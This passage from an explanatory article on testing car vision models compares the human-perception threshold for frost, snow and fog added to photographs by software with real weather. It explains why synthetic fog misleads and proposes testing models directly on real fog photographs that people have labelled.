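Beyond the human threshold, the requirement doesn't apply, but a car may still encounter those conditions. An engineer could require better-than-human performance there, or have the car slow down or stop. The minimum requirement should be based on the conditions in which the car will operate, with the human threshold as one part of the evidence.

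### Simulated and real weather

The thresholds for frost apply to frost added to photographs by software, and real frost may affect people and models differently. In their own list, Hu and colleagues mark one snow function and one shadow function "Not realistic" and one fog function "not so good". These are informal judgments, and they keep other snow and fog functions in the list.

In Agnihotri and colleagues' street scenes, synthetic fog, unlike synthetic snow, was a poor guide to how models perform in the real weather. One likely reason is that real fog hides distant cars more than near ones, whereas ImageNet-C's fog function adds a random cloud pattern regardless of distance. A system could cope with this pattern and still miss a distant car in real fog.

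No study appears to have compared how well people recognise objects in real and simulated versions of the same weather, so it is unknown whether a human threshold from one applies to the other. The comparison is difficult because the visual change score requires a clean original, which a photograph taken in fog doesn't have. A fixed camera could photograph the same street on a clear day, but traffic and shadows would have moved, and those differences would count as lost information in the score.

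A tester could avoid the problem by applying the original rule directly to real photographs taken in fog. The model would have to recognise the objects that people recognised in them. This requires human answers for every test photograph instead of one threshold per corruption, but it doesn't depend on how realistic a simulation is.
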